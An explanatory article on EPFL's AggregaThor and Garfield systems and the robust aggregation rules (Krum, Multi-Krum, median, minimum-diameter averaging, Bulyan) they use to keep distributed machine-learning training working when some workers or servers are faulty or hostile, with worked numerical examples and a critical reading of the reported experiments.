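# Rachid Guerraoui's AggregaThor and Garfield: systems for Byzantine-resilient machine learning

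## Why one faulty machine can ruin training, and which rules can replace averaging

AggregaThor and Garfield are research systems for training a machine-learning model across many computers when some may be faulty or hostile. Both come from the Distributed Computing Laboratory that Rachid Guerraoui heads at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first system as an extension of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020) followed with a library that also supports PyTorch. Ordinary distributed training averages what the machines send, whereas these systems use a more robust statistic.

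Computer scientists call these faults Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A Byzantine machine may behave in any way, whether because of a bug, a hardware fault, bad data or an attacker.

Guerraoui brought this fault model to machine learning from distributed computing, where he had long worked on protocols that keep a service running when some of its computers send false messages. EcoCloud, an EPFL research centre, gave the reasons for the project in 2018. Work on applications such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving assumed that workers functioned perfectly, while growing data and models required ever more computing power. In a 2025 interview with the computing society ACM, Guerraoui called robustness the most important challenge of machine learning. EPFL's *Trustworthy AI without Trusted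 Data* (2025) quotes him asking whether one can build trustworthy AI "without trusting any individual source of data". He argues there that a bad cancer diagnosis does great harm, unlike a bad film recommendation. Guerraoui, Gupta and Rafael Pinot collected the theory in a 2024 textbook, *Robust Machine Learning*.

### How one worker defeats the average

A model has d parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts step by step to reduce the model's error. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, a computer takes a small random batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of d numbers that measure how the error responds to a change in each parameter. The computer then moves the parameters a small step against the gradient to lower the error.

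This work splits easily. A parameter server ("server" for short) holds the model and sends it to n workers. Each worker computes a gradient on its own share of the data, and the server combines the n gradients and updates the model:

new model = old model − γ · F(G₁, …, Gₙ)

Here γ is the step size, G₁ to Gₙ are the workers' gradients, and F is the aggregation rule. In ordinary training, F is the average. Each gradient is a noisy estimate because it comes from a random batch, and averaging n of them cancels much of the noise, so training needs fewer steps.

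Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, proved that no rule of this kind survives a single Byzantine worker. Their result covers every linear combination, meaning every rule that multiplies the gradients by fixed non-zero weights λ₁ to λₙ and adds them up. The argument takes one line. Suppose an attacker controls worker n and would like the server to end up with some vector U. The attacker sends

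(U − λ₁G₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Gₙ₋₁) / λₙ

and everything the honest workers sent cancels out.

Suppose five workers train a model with one parameter, and one of the workers is Byzantine (n = 5, f = 1, where f is the assumed number of Byzantine workers). The honest workers send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.075. The Byzantine worker sends −20, which brings the average of all five to −3.14. The model then moves in the wrong direction, about three times as far as it should have moved in the right one. An attacker could instead freeze training by sending −4.3, which makes the average zero.

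An attacker must know the other gradients to move the average to a chosen value. The theory assumes that Byzantine workers can see what the honest ones send, work together, and know the aggregation rule. A broken machine can ruin the average without any of this, by sending a large enough wrong number. For honest workers, however, the theory makes the problem easier by assuming that their gradients are independent estimates of the same true gradient. Blanchard and colleagues list biases in local datasets among the causes of failure, so an honest worker with unusual data also counts as faulty.

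The classical remedy for Byzantine machines in distributed computing is state machine replication, in which several computers run the same operations in the same order and agree on each result. In *Brief Announcement*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues considered two ways to apply it to workers. If the workers agree on a batch of data, each must receive that batch and repeat the same heavy computation, which removes the benefit of having many workers. If they agree on an update instead, they cannot check that anyone computed it from real data. Damaskinos and colleagues add that even honest workers produce different gradients from different random batches, so agreeing on one gradient discards the rest. Replication is still a sensible way to protect the server, which does a single deterministic job, but AggregaThor assumes that the server is honest.

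### Krum and Multi-Krum

Since agreement takes too many resources, the server has to judge the gradients by comparing them. It could pick the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but this rule only works against one Byzantine worker and fails against two. All but one of the attackers can send huge vectors that drag the centre of the whole set far from the honest gradients. The last attacker then sends that centre, which by definition has the smallest sum of squared distances. For instance, add a fifth honest value of 1.2 to the example and let two Byzantine workers send −100 and −15.75. The value −15.75 has the smallest sum, about 8,518, compared with 10,435 for the best honest value, 0.8.

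Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire, repairs this by ignoring distant gradients:

1. For each gradient, find its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours among the others.
2. Add up the squared distances to those neighbours. The sum is the gradient's score.
3. Return the gradient with the lowest score.

In the five-worker example, n − f − 2 is 2, so each value's score is the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 1.0 are 1.1 and 0.8, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The scores of 1.1, 0.8 and 1.4 are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.25, and the Byzantine value −20 scores about 874. Krum returns 1.0 because it has the lowest score.

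Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers so that each score covers at least f + 1 neighbours. A Byzantine gradient has at most f − 1 accomplices, so at least two of its neighbours are honest, and its score will be high if it is far from them. The server must compare every pair of gradients across all d coordinates, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to n²d. This growth is only linear in d, which matters a great deal when a model has billions of parameters.

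Krum can select a Byzantine gradient, but only one that is close to honest ones. If the Byzantine worker in the example sends 1.05 instead of −20, its gradient scores 0.005 and wins, which does no harm. Blanchard and colleagues use this closeness to prove that Krum's output points on average within a fixed angle, less than 90 degrees, of the true gradient, provided that honest gradients differ little compared with the true gradient's length. Under further technical assumptions, training then reaches a region where the error surface is almost flat.

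Krum returns only one gradient, so it loses the noise reduction that averaging provides, which slows training. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) estimate that with no attacker present, Krum can need up to n times as many steps as averaging. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. With m = 2 in the example, it keeps 1.0 and 1.1 and returns 1.05. Multi-Krum needs no more workers or computation than Krum, so there is little reason to run plain Krum.

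The 2017 work mentioned Multi-Krum without a guarantee. Damaskinos and colleagues supplied one in 2019, for any m up to n − f − 2. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) call their own result the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, even though El Mhamdi also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Their claim holds only under a stricter measure, the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest gradients, in the worst case. With 20 workers, two of them Byzantine, their formulas give upper bounds on this ratio of about 6.6 for Krum and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = n − f, which is slightly more gradients than the 2019 proof allows. The true values may be closer together, but the bounds agree with the experiments the paper cites, in which Multi-Krum beat Krum on both robustness and speed.

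### Median and minimum-diameter averaging

The coordinate-wise median requires the least computation of the alternatives. For each parameter separately, the server sorts the n values it received and takes the middle one, which is 1.0 in the example. The rule needs only 2f + 1 workers, a bare honest majority, because the middle value then either is honest or lies between two honest values. Its running time grows with nd, like that of plain averaging. Like Krum, it wastes most of the honest work, since it uses only one value per parameter. Guerraoui and colleagues credit Multi-Krum with faster convergence. The median makes sense when the server has little computing power to spare, or when nearly half the workers are suspect.

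Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) wastes much less. The server looks at every group of n − f gradients, measures the largest distance between any two members, and averages the group in which that distance is smallest. The four honest values in the example span 0.6, while any group of four that includes −20 spans at least 21.1, so MDA returns 1.075, the average of the honest values. MDA needs only 2f + 1 workers, and it tolerates noisier honest gradients than Krum or the median when f is a small share of n.

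This rule can require examining too many groups. With 40 workers, there are 40 groups if one worker is suspect and about 131 billion if 19 are. Blanchard and colleagues considered this approach in 2017 and dismissed it because it required too much computation. That is right if f grows with n. If f stays at one or two, the computation grows only polynomially with n and is manageable, and Garfield includes the rule. It suits a well-run cluster where only occasional failures are expected.

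### Weak resilience, strong resilience and Bulyan

The guarantee for Krum and Multi-Krum promises less than it may seem to. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call it weak resilience: despite f Byzantine workers, training settles at a point where the gradient is zero. The error surface of a neural network has many such points, and some of them are poor models. An attacker can thus leave the theorem intact and still ruin the result. (A feeble Byzantine worker may even help, since a wrong step sometimes carries the model out of a poor spot.)

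An attacker can do this because gradients have so many dimensions. Damaskinos and colleagues explain it with a cube. The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 is √2, that of a cube is √3, and in d dimensions it is √d. Two gradients that differ slightly in every coordinate are therefore far apart overall, and a rule based only on overall distance has to accept such differences.

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and two honest gradients typically differ by 0.01 in each. The distance between them is then 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10. An attacker takes the average of the honest gradients, which lies about 7 from each of them, and adds 7 to a single coordinate. The result lies about 10 from every honest gradient, the same distance that separates the honest gradients from one another, so Krum cannot distinguish it from them by distance. But the error in that coordinate is 700 times the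 ordinary disagreement. The attacker can repeat this at every step and steer the model towards a bad solution. This margin, which the literature calls the attacker's leeway, grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters.

Strong resilience adds a condition to rule this out. Each coordinate of the combined gradient must also stay close to the same coordinate of some honest worker's gradient, within a distance of order 1/√d. *AGGREGATHOR* attributes this property to only two schemes of its time, and one of them, Draco, makes each worker compute several gradients per step. The other is Bulyan, which *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced together with the attack. Bulyan runs in two stages:

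1. Apply Krum, set the winner aside, and apply Krum again to the gradients that remain, until n − 2f − 2 gradients have been set aside.
2. For each coordinate, take the median of the selected gradients and average the n − 4f − 2 values closest to it.

The attacker's gradient in the invented example may well pass the distance test in stage one. In stage two, the server drops the gradient's doctored coordinate because it is 7 away from a cluster of values about 0.01 apart.

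Bulyan needs n to be at least 4f + 3, because the last run of Krum has 2f + 3 gradients left to choose from, exactly its minimum, and stage two needs at least one value to average. For f = 1 that means at least seven workers, so the five-worker example is too small. The amount of computation again grows with n²d. AggregaThor uses Multi-Krum instead of Krum inside Bulyan, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that without Byzantine workers, this version trains at roughly (n − 2f)/n times the speed of averaging, counted in steps.

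El-Mhamdi and colleagues think weak resilience is often enough in practice, but their argument offers little reassurance beyond the cases of broken machines and casual vandals. To find a gradient that is harmful but still accepted, an attacker must collect every honest gradient before it reaches the server and solve an optimization problem. This takes at least on the order of nd/ε operations, where n is the number of workers, d the number of parameters and ε the precision. With 100 workers, a billion parameters and a precision of 10⁻⁹, that is 10²⁰ operations for every training step. The number is so large mainly because ε is so small. At a precision of one per cent, the same formula gives 10¹³ operations, which a modern graphics card can do in about a second, and there is no obvious reason an attacker would need nine correct digits.

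### Choosing a rule

The rules differ most in how many Byzantine workers they can tolerate. The fourth column of the table shows the maximum for a cluster of 20.

| Rule | Workers needed | Computing cost grows with | Most Byzantine workers among 20 | Result in the five-worker example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | any number, all honest | nd | 0 | −3.14 |
| Median | 2f + 1 | nd | 9 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 2f + 3 | n²d | 8 | 1.0 |
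| Multi-Krum | 2f + 3 | n²d | 8 | 1.05 |
| MDA | 2f + 1 | number of groups, plus n²d | 9 | 1.075 |
| Bulyan | 4f + 3 | n²d | 4 | needs 7 workers |

Guerraoui and colleagues advise using Bulyan for models with millions of parameters and a strong adversary. For small models, they would choose a rule based on how noisy the honest gradients are, since each rule tolerates a different amount of noise. *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) reports experiments that fit this advice, with every rule configured for four Byzantine machines. When nobody attacked, the median and Krum lost the most accuracy and Bulyan lost almost none. Under attack, plain averaging collapsed and Bulyan was among the steadiest. Nearly every modern neural network has millions of parameters, so the advice favors Bulyan in almost every case where an attack is a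 serious possibility. To use Bulyan with 20 workers, an operator must be confident that no more than four of them are Byzantine.

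## AggregaThor: tolerating faulty workers in TensorFlow

A robust rule protects a model only if every worker's contribution has to pass through it, and TensorFlow did not ensure this. Georgios Damaskinos, Arsany Guirguis and Sébastien Rouault wrote AggregaThor to fix this. El Mhamdi designed the algorithms and proved the guarantees, and Guerraoui supervised the project.

### The threat model

Damaskinos and colleagues trust the server completely and assume that one adversary controls f of the n workers. The adversary has unlimited computing power, and its workers can communicate with one another instantly. It can read the whole training set and every honest gradient, and it aims to make training settle on a different model from the one honest workers would have reached. On a conference poster, Damaskinos and colleagues called the Byzantine workers omniscient but not omnipotent, meaning that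 they cannot alter another worker's message and can influence training only through the gradients they send.

The model also assumes that every worker, even a Byzantine one, sends something at each step. By default, TensorFlow waits forever for a machine that does not answer, so a worker could halt training by sending nothing. Only AggregaThor's version for unreliable networks, described below, has a timeout.

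For owners who do not trust their server, Damaskinos and colleagues suggest replicating it and having each worker use the model that two thirds of the copies send. They did not build this, and AggregaThor supports only one server.

### Closing the back door in TensorFlow

TensorFlow represents a computation as a graph of operations, with data flowing between them. In version 1.10, which AggregaThor extends, all the machines in a cluster share one graph, and any machine can run any operation on any other. TensorFlow's own example of distributed training used this to let each worker write its updates directly to the shared parameters. A Byzantine worker can therefore bypass the aggregation rule, Multi-Krum, by repeatedly overwriting the model with numbers of its choice.

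Damaskinos and colleagues made two changes:

1. They patched TensorFlow so that the server discards any graph, or any request to run one, that comes from another machine.
2. They made the server build the whole graph, including the parts that the workers run.

Normally, each worker builds its own copy of the graph and sends update operations to the server, but a patched server would reject these operations. AggregaThor's second change is therefore to have the server send tasks to the workers, which return only gradients.

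The patch, as Guerraoui and colleagues describe it, protects the server but not the workers. Honest workers must keep accepting graphs from the network because that is how they receive their tasks. TensorFlow's security guide still warns that the program each machine runs to receive graphs has no authorization, accepts connections from anywhere and executes any graph it receives. A Byzantine worker could apparently send code to an honest worker and take it over, which would raise the number of Byzantine workers above f. The threat model assumes this does not happen, so an operator would have to prevent it, for instance with a firewall that blocks connections between workers. Guerraoui and colleagues later called the shared graph a critical vulnerability and gave each machine its own graph in Garfield.

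The installation guide by Damaskinos and colleagues lists the TensorFlow patches as optional for ordinary training, but someone who skips them apparently gets the robust rule without the locked server.

A smaller hazard is that a worker can send values that are not ordinary numbers. Computers return "NaN" (not a number) for invalid operations such as zero divided by zero, and a single NaN turns any sum that contains it into NaN. AggregaThor's versions of Multi-Krum and Bulyan can handle NaN and infinite values, so a worker cannot break the server's arithmetic by sending them.

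### How many gradients the server may average

The *Supplementary proofs* published with AggregaThor extend Krum's weak resilience to Multi-Krum for any m up to n − f − 2. Each gradient that Multi-Krum selects lies, in expectation, within a cone around the true gradient. Because the cone is convex, the average of m such gradients also lies within it, so the server still moves in a useful direction.

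Inside Bulyan, the limit is n − 2f − 2, and the result is strong resilience. With 19 workers, four of them Byzantine, the server may average 13 gradients under Multi-Krum and use nine under Bulyan. (One passage of the AggregaThor paper gives the larger limit for Bulyan as well, but the proofs and the poster both give the smaller one.)

The proof has a demanding condition. Let g be the true gradient and σ the typical error of an honest gradient in one coordinate, so that its typical error over all d coordinates is √d · σ. The proof requires

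η · √d · σ < ‖g‖, where η = √(2 · (n − f + (f·m + f²·(m + 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)))

and ‖g‖ is the length of g. For n = 19, f = 4 and m = 13, η is about 9.6, so the true gradient must be nearly ten times as long as the typical error of an honest one. With only one Byzantine worker and m = 16, the factor is still about 6.4. The condition also becomes harder to meet as training goes on, since the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise from random batches normally does not.

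Like the 2019 proof, a proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) casts doubt on Bareilles and colleagues' claim to have given the first robustness proof for Multi-Krum in 2026. The 2022 proof covers a variant called Multi-Krum*, which can tolerate any minority of Byzantine workers because it scores each gradient by its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours instead of n − f − 2. Bareilles and colleagues count neighbours in the same way, so the two works appear to analyse the same rule with different measures of robustness. The 2026 result is still useful for choosing m, the number of gradients the server keeps. Its upper bound on the error is constant for small m and then falls as m grows, so a larger m can improve the guarantee as well as the speed. For 19 workers, four of them Byzantine, the bound is about 7.9 at m = 1 and 5.5 at m = 13.

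The gain in speed comes from averaging out noise. If the honest gradients are independent, the average of m of them has 1/m the variance of a single gradient. When noise is the main obstacle, the error after a fixed number of steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and the number of steps needed to reach a fixed error in proportion to 1/m. The *Supplementary proofs* put Multi-Krum's speed without attackers at √(m/n) times that of averaging, whereas El-Mhamdi and colleagues give m/n. Since both measure speed by the number of steps needed, m/n seems the better formula. For m = 13 and n = 19, it predicts 46% more steps than averaging, compared with 21% for the square root. The slowdown may not appear if each worker uses a large batch, because its gradient then contains little noise.

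### What protection costs when nobody attacks

The main experiment measured the overhead of AggregaThor's protection when every worker was honest. Damaskinos and colleagues used 20 machines from Grid5000, a French research cluster, each with two eight-core processors and a 10-gigabit network connection. One machine was the server and 19 were workers. They trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, and reserved 10,000 of the pictures for testing. Each worker computed its gradient on 250 pictures at a time. They set f to 4, the most that Bulyan allows with 19 workers.

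Ordinary TensorFlow reached half of its final accuracy in 3 minutes and 9 seconds.

| System | Time to half of TensorFlow's final accuracy | Extra time | Share of run time spent on aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 189 s | – | not reported |
| AggregaThor with averaging | about 202 s | 7% | not reported |
| AggregaThor with Multi-Krum | about 225 s | 19% | 27% |
| AggregaThor with Bulyan | about 270 s | 43% | 52% |
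| AggregaThor with the median | not reported | not reported | 35% |

The 19% and 43% that Damaskinos and colleagues report as the overhead of weak and strong resilience are therefore extra time to reach an early milestone, for one small model on one cluster. They do not measure a loss of accuracy or the time to finish training. Part of the extra time is unrelated to robustness, since AggregaThor was 7% slower than TensorFlow even when it only averaged the gradients. Compared with averaging in AggregaThor, Multi-Krum took about 11% longer and Bulyan about 34% longer.

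Damaskinos and colleagues attribute the two figures to computation alone, not to noisier updates. They note that the median, which keeps only one value per parameter, needed no more updates than TensorFlow at this batch size. With batches of 20 pictures, noise did matter, and the median never reached TensorFlow's accuracy, though Multi-Krum and Bulyan did.

The last column suggests a larger slowdown for each update. Bulyan's aggregation takes 52% of the run time, so an update takes about twice as long as it would with no aggregation. Multi-Krum's aggregation takes 27%, so an update takes 37% longer. These numbers are hard to reconcile with slowdowns of 43% and 19%, even allowing for the time TensorFlow needs to compute an average, and the paper does not explain the difference. Bulyan would probably slow another job by more than 43% if the model is this small.

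It is also odd that the median took a larger share than Multi-Krum, since in theory it needs far less computation. This is probably because finding a middle value requires many comparisons and branches, which processors handle slowly, while Multi-Krum's distances require only simple arithmetic that AggregaThor spreads over all the processor's cores.

With up to six workers, all the TensorFlow-based systems processed the same number of batches per second. With more than six, the systems using robust rules were slower than the others, and Bulyan was the slowest. Multi-Krum compares every pair of gradients, which means 15 comparisons with six workers and 153 with 18.

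The gap was smaller for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 23.5 million parameters. Aggregation takes longer for a larger model, but computing a ResNet-50 gradient requires so much more work that aggregation becomes a minor part of each step. This benefit depends on the amount of computation per parameter, so a model that is merely larger would not necessarily show it. All these measurements used CPUs. If the workers had computed their gradients faster, on GPUs, while the server stayed the same, aggregation would have taken a larger share of each step.

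Declaring more Byzantine workers made AggregaThor process more batches per second because the server had less to compute. With 19 workers, raising f, the declared number of Byzantine workers, from 1 to 4 cuts the number of rounds in Bulyan from 15 to 9 and the number of neighbours in each Multi-Krum score from 16 to 13. The server also averages fewer gradients, so each update is noisier. In the experiments, Bulyan reached a given accuracy slightly sooner with f = 4 than with f = 1, while Multi-Krum reached it slightly later. These differences were small enough that an operator can ignore them and choose f according to the expected number of faults.

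### Comparison with Draco

Draco (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) was the only earlier system of this kind that researchers had tested at a realistic scale. It gives the same examples to several workers instead of using statistical rules. In the simplest version, tolerating f Byzantine workers requires groups of 2f + 1 workers, whose members all compute the same sum of gradients. Honest members return identical sums, so the server can take the majority answer from each group and add these together. This gives the exact total, so the final model is identical to one trained without attackers. Chen and colleagues also proved that no scheme can guarantee an exact result with fewer than 2f + 1 copies of each gradient. To tolerate four Byzantine workers, each worker must therefore do nine times the usual work.

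Chen and colleagues reported that Draco was several times to orders of magnitude faster than median-based methods, whereas Damaskinos and colleagues found that it processed at least ten times fewer batches per second than any of the TensorFlow-based systems. These findings are compatible because the experiments compared Draco with different methods. Chen and colleagues used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients, which a server can find only by a slow search. The comparison by Damaskinos and colleagues included Multi-Krum and Bulyan, which don't need such a search.

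Damaskinos and colleagues attribute Draco's slowness mainly to the repeated gradients. But its throughput was almost the same for f = 1, where each worker computes three gradients, as for f = 4, where each computes nine. Other factors must also have slowed Draco considerably, such as encoding and decoding the gradients, or differences between PyTorch, which Draco uses, and TensorFlow. So although the factor of ten is a fair comparison of the two programs, it doesn't reliably measure the difference between their underlying methods.

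Draco needs only 2f + 1 workers, while Bulyan needs 4f + 3, and Draco's guarantee holds however noisy the gradients are. But several workers must process the same examples, which rules it out for hospitals or phone users who keep their data private. AggregaThor lets each worker use its own examples, provided they all come from the same distribution. Draco suits an operator who owns all the data, expects very few faults and has enough computing power to repeat work.

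### Corrupted data and lost packets

Damaskinos and colleagues also tested AggregaThor with actual faults. In the simplest test, one of the 19 workers sent corrupted data. Training with ordinary TensorFlow diverged, while AggregaThor with f = 1 learned about as well as TensorFlow did with no faulty worker. This confirms that a single broken machine can ruin an unprotected run and that a robust rule prevents it. The test provides little evidence about how AggregaThor handles a skilled attacker. For that case, the paper gives proofs and estimates how much computation the attacker would need, but it reports no experiment.

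AggregaThor also uses its tolerance of faulty workers to handle lost packets. Computers normally exchange gradients over TCP, which resends every lost packet and halves its sending rate after a loss. UDP, a simpler protocol, sends each packet once and does not check whether it arrived. Because the server can treat the sender of an incomplete gradient as one more Byzantine worker, Damaskinos and colleagues added a UDP-based channel, lossyMPI, to TensorFlow. When a timeout expires, the receiver fills the gaps with random values and relies on the aggregation rule to tolerate them.

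The researchers considered two simpler ways to handle lost packets while keeping ordinary averaging. The server could discard any incomplete gradient, but this works only if losses are rare. A gradient with 1.75 million parameters occupies about 7 megabytes, or nearly 5,000 packets of the usual size, so if the network loses one packet in ten, practically no gradient arrives complete. Alternatively, the server could mark the missing values and average whatever arrived for each parameter, which they call selective averaging. All three methods performed about equally well when the researchers added no artificial losses.

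For the harder test, Damaskinos and colleagues made the network drop 10% of packets, a rate they consider high for a data centre but realistic for long-distance links. They used Multi-Krum with f = 8, its maximum for 19 workers, and sent gradients over UDP from eight workers. AggregaThor reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow over TCP. Both were about ten times slower than without the artificial losses, a slowdown the researchers attribute to TCP's reduced sending rate. AggregaThor was also affected because its other 11 workers still used TCP, as did the server when it sent out the model. TensorFlow's ordinary averaging diverged over UDP.

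The speedup is real, but 30% accuracy is a low target when random guessing gives 10%. The eight workers with unreliable connections were already the most Byzantine workers Multi-Krum is guaranteed to tolerate, so a single attacker among the other 11 would have exceeded that limit. Damaskinos and colleagues also reported no result for selective averaging at the 10% loss rate, so the experiment does not show that an operator who only wants to survive a bad network needs a Byzantine-resilient rule.

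## Garfield: tolerating faulty servers, and the cost of each layout

AggregaThor still relies on one server that nobody checks. A Byzantine server can ignore every gradient it receives and write any numbers into the model, so a robust rule helps only if the server running it can be trusted. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital or bank whose branches train a model together, where both the workers and the server must withstand attack. Garfield lets an operator replicate the server or do without one. Guirguis and Rouault, who had worked on AggregaThor, wrote Garfield with Jérémy Max Plassmann and Anton Alexandre Ragot, and Guerraoui again supervised.

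### Separate graphs and two calls

AggregaThor trains only with TensorFlow and only on CPUs. Garfield has TensorFlow and PyTorch versions, both of which can use GPUs. Programs written for either framework keep their usual interfaces.

In the TensorFlow version, every machine builds a complete copy of the graph and exchanges only data with the others, so a Byzantine worker cannot send code to an honest one. The copies take up more memory, which Guerraoui and colleagues consider necessary. Garfield also has to give up TensorFlow's optimized communication. To send a gradient, a machine must leave the TensorFlow runtime and convert the numbers into a format for gRPC, a general system for calls between computers. The receiver then converts them back. Guerraoui and colleagues found that these conversions took noticeable time. The PyTorch version does not need them, and it can aggregate one layer's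 gradients while another layer's are still in transit.

The usual selection algorithms for finding a median run badly on GPUs because they branch constantly, while GPUs run threads in groups of, say, 32 that all execute the same instruction. Guerraoui and colleagues built their median from a step that orders three numbers using only comparisons and arithmetic. With gradients of ten million parameters, this median took nearly the same time as plain averaging, which needed about 8 milliseconds for fewer than 15 gradients. The time for Multi-Krum, MDA and Bulyan grew with the square of the number of gradients.

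Two calls handle nearly all the communication:

- **get_gradients** takes the number of the current step and a number q. It asks the workers for gradients and returns the first q that arrive.
- **get_models** does the same for the models that other servers hold.

Workers send a gradient only when a server requests one. PyTorch's own distributed calls, like TensorFlow's, can wait forever for a machine that has crashed. A server can avoid this by waiting for fewer replies than there are workers.

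In their TensorFlow experiments, Guerraoui and colleagues used 18 workers and assumed that three might be Byzantine. If messages can take any length of time, the server cannot distinguish a silent attacker from a slow honest worker, so the operator can safely set q, the number of replies to wait for, no higher than 15. The three missing workers may all be honest, in which case all three Byzantine workers are among the 15. Bulyan needs 4f + 3 gradients, which is exactly 15 for f = 3. Tolerating a fourth Byzantine worker on such a network would require 5f + 3 = 23 workers, or 19 if the network had a reliable time limit.

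### One server, several servers or none

With a single trusted server, Garfield's training loop is the same as AggregaThor's, except that the server collects the gradients by calling get_gradients. This layout takes a few lines of code in Garfield and, according to Guerraoui and colleagues, hundreds in AggregaThor.

With several servers, each one repeats these steps:

1. Collect gradients from all but f of the workers, combine them and update its own copy of the model.
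2. Call get_models to collect models from all but the assumed number of Byzantine servers.
3. Combine those models with a robust rule and replace its own model with the result.

This design comes from ByzSGD, an algorithm El-Mhamdi and colleagues introduced in 2020. Keeping the servers' copies identical by classical replication would require them to repeatedly send one another gradients and models of up to several hundred megabytes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observed that the copies don't need to be identical for training, as long as they stay close together and end up at a good model.

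In ByzSGD, each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the models it receives from the servers, so a Byzantine server cannot easily mislead it. The worker computes a gradient for this median model and sends it to every server. Each server uses MDA to combine the gradients that arrive first, so the servers' models slowly drift apart. Every T steps (333 in the experiments), the servers exchange models and each takes the median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this brings the honest servers' models closer together on average and that, as the step size shrinks to zero, they all converge to a point where the gradient is zero.

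The number of servers follows from the same reasoning as the number of workers. With f Byzantine servers, a server can wait for only n − f models, and a median needs at least 2f + 1 of them, so n must be at least 3f + 1. Guerraoui and colleagues give this as Garfield's condition, but ByzSGD requires 3f + 2. Without the extra server, taking medians may not bring the honest copies of the model closer together. For example, four servers might hold copies of a one-parameter model, with one server Byzantine and the honest copies at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. If one server receives 1.0, 1.3 and a Byzantine 100, its median is 1.3. If another receives 1.0, 1.3 and −100, its median is 1.0, and the copies are as far apart as before. With a fifth server, whose value is 1.2, each server can wait for four models. The median of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 100 is 1.25, and that of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and −100 is 1.1, which halves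 the gap.

Guerraoui and colleagues used six servers in their TensorFlow experiments, which satisfies both conditions for one Byzantine server. Each server then combines five models. Bulyan would need seven, so the servers have to combine them with another rule, such as the median. The PyTorch experiments used three servers, one of which could be Byzantine. Three servers are enough for a median if every server always answers in time, but the paper's condition requires more.

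Tolerating each additional faulty server therefore requires three more servers, and every server must communicate with every worker. With 18 workers, one trusted server sends 18 models and receives 18 gradients, or 36 messages per step. Four servers that also exchange models with each other at every step need 156 messages, and seven need 294.

ByzSGD can send fewer messages if the network is synchronous, meaning that delays have a known limit. On most steps, each worker then fetches a model from only one server and applies two tests to it. One checks whether the gradient changes unusually fast as the model changes, and the other checks whether the model is too far from the worker's own forecast of the next update. If the model fails, the worker tries the next server. This raised the number of model updates per second by up to 70%.

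In the peer-to-peer layout, every machine is both a worker and a server. Each one collects gradients from all but f of the machines, combines them, updates its model, and then collects and combines models in the same way. This layout suits organizations that want to keep their data private, but their data often differ, which makes the honest machines' models diverge. Garfield can therefore add a contraction step before the update. Each machine shares its combined gradient, collects the others' and combines them again, for as many rounds as the operator chooses.

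In the peer-to-peer layout, every machine sends to every other, so the number of messages grows with the square of the number of machines. One exchange among 18 machines takes 18 × 17 = 306 messages, and one among 36 takes 1,260. Each step needs at least two exchanges, one for gradients and one for models, and every contraction round adds another. Guerraoui and colleagues measured communication time and found that it also rose with the square of the number of machines in this layout, but only linearly in ordinary PyTorch training. Peer to peer was the only layout whose throughput did not improve as they added workers.

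### What each layout costs

Guerraoui and colleagues timed the layouts on six image classifiers, ranging from about 80,000 to 129 million parameters. No machine misbehaved in these tests. The table gives the extra time per model update compared with the unprotected baseline, so 100% means an update took twice as long.

| Layout | Extra time on CPUs | Extra time on GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One trusted server, Byzantine workers | 69–492% | 5–219% |
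| Crash tolerance only | 83–537% | 7–286% |
| Several servers, Byzantine workers and servers | 88–544% | 14–292% |
| Peer to peer | 161–1135% | 24–429% |

The ranges are wide mainly because the models differ in size. For small models, the extra time relative to the baseline grows with the number of parameters, since the robust rule has more to compute. Beyond a certain size it levels off, because communication then takes up most of the time and grows in proportion to model size in the baseline too.

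The two columns differ in more than hardware. Guerraoui and colleagues attribute the lower GPU figures partly to faster aggregation and partly to the smaller number of machines. Their description of the setup suggests that the GPU runs used 10 workers and three servers, instead of 18 and six. The GPU runs also used Multi-Krum on a synchronous network, whereas the CPU runs used Bulyan without a time limit. An operator who followed the paper's condition of 3f + 1 servers would need at least four, and would probably see more overhead than the GPU column shows.

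El-Mhamdi and colleagues reported lower throughput overheads for ByzSGD, 28–220% without a time limit and 24–176% on a synchronous network, using the same type of machine as Garfield's CPU tests. Garfield's servers exchange models at every step, while ByzSGD's do so only every 333 steps. But with six servers and 18 workers, these exchanges make up only 30 of 246 messages, so they are unlikely to account for the whole gap. The conversions in Garfield's TensorFlow version may also contribute.

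The crash-tolerant version is a simple protocol that Guerraoui and colleagues built for comparison. Several servers each average the gradients from all the workers, but the workers fetch the model from only one server, the primary. If the primary stops responding, they switch to the next server. This protects training against a server that stops, but not against one that sends wrong values. The crash-tolerant version took longer than Garfield with one trusted server, because sending every gradient to several servers takes more time than running a robust rule on one.

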